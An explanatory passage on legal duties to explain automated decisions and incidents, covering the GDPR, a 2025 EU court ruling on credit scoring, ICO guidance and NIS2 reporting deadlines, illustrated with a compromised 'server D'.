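The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without meaningful human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Automatically ranking alerts about servers would rarely qualify, but automatically locking an employee out of work might. Delseny and colleagues noted in 2021 that the regulation doesn't specify how complete the information has to be.

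The EU Court of Justice gave part of the answer in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

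The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, though the court did not say how to test whether an explanation is faithful. A counterfactual is easier to defend than an attribution because the company can run the altered case and keep the result.

*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, separates explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of the process behind a system. Process explanations include the steps an organisation took to make its system accurate, secure and reliable, and who was responsible at each stage. An organisation with a good assurance case would already have most of this material.

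As adopted in 2022, the EU's NIS2 directive covers many medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Within a month of that notification, they must submit a final report describing the incident, its severity and impact, the measures taken, and the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it.

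The final report under NIS2 explains the event rather than any software. If server D had belonged to an organisation under NIS2, the report would have had to cover the account that had no password. An organisation that uses AI to find the root cause should attach the records that support it, since an AI can name the right cause without having examined the evidence. Those records have to exist before the report is due. If the notification for server D had been sent three days after the break-in, the final report would have been due around 13 December 2021, ten days before anyone took a snapshot of the server for forensic analysis.
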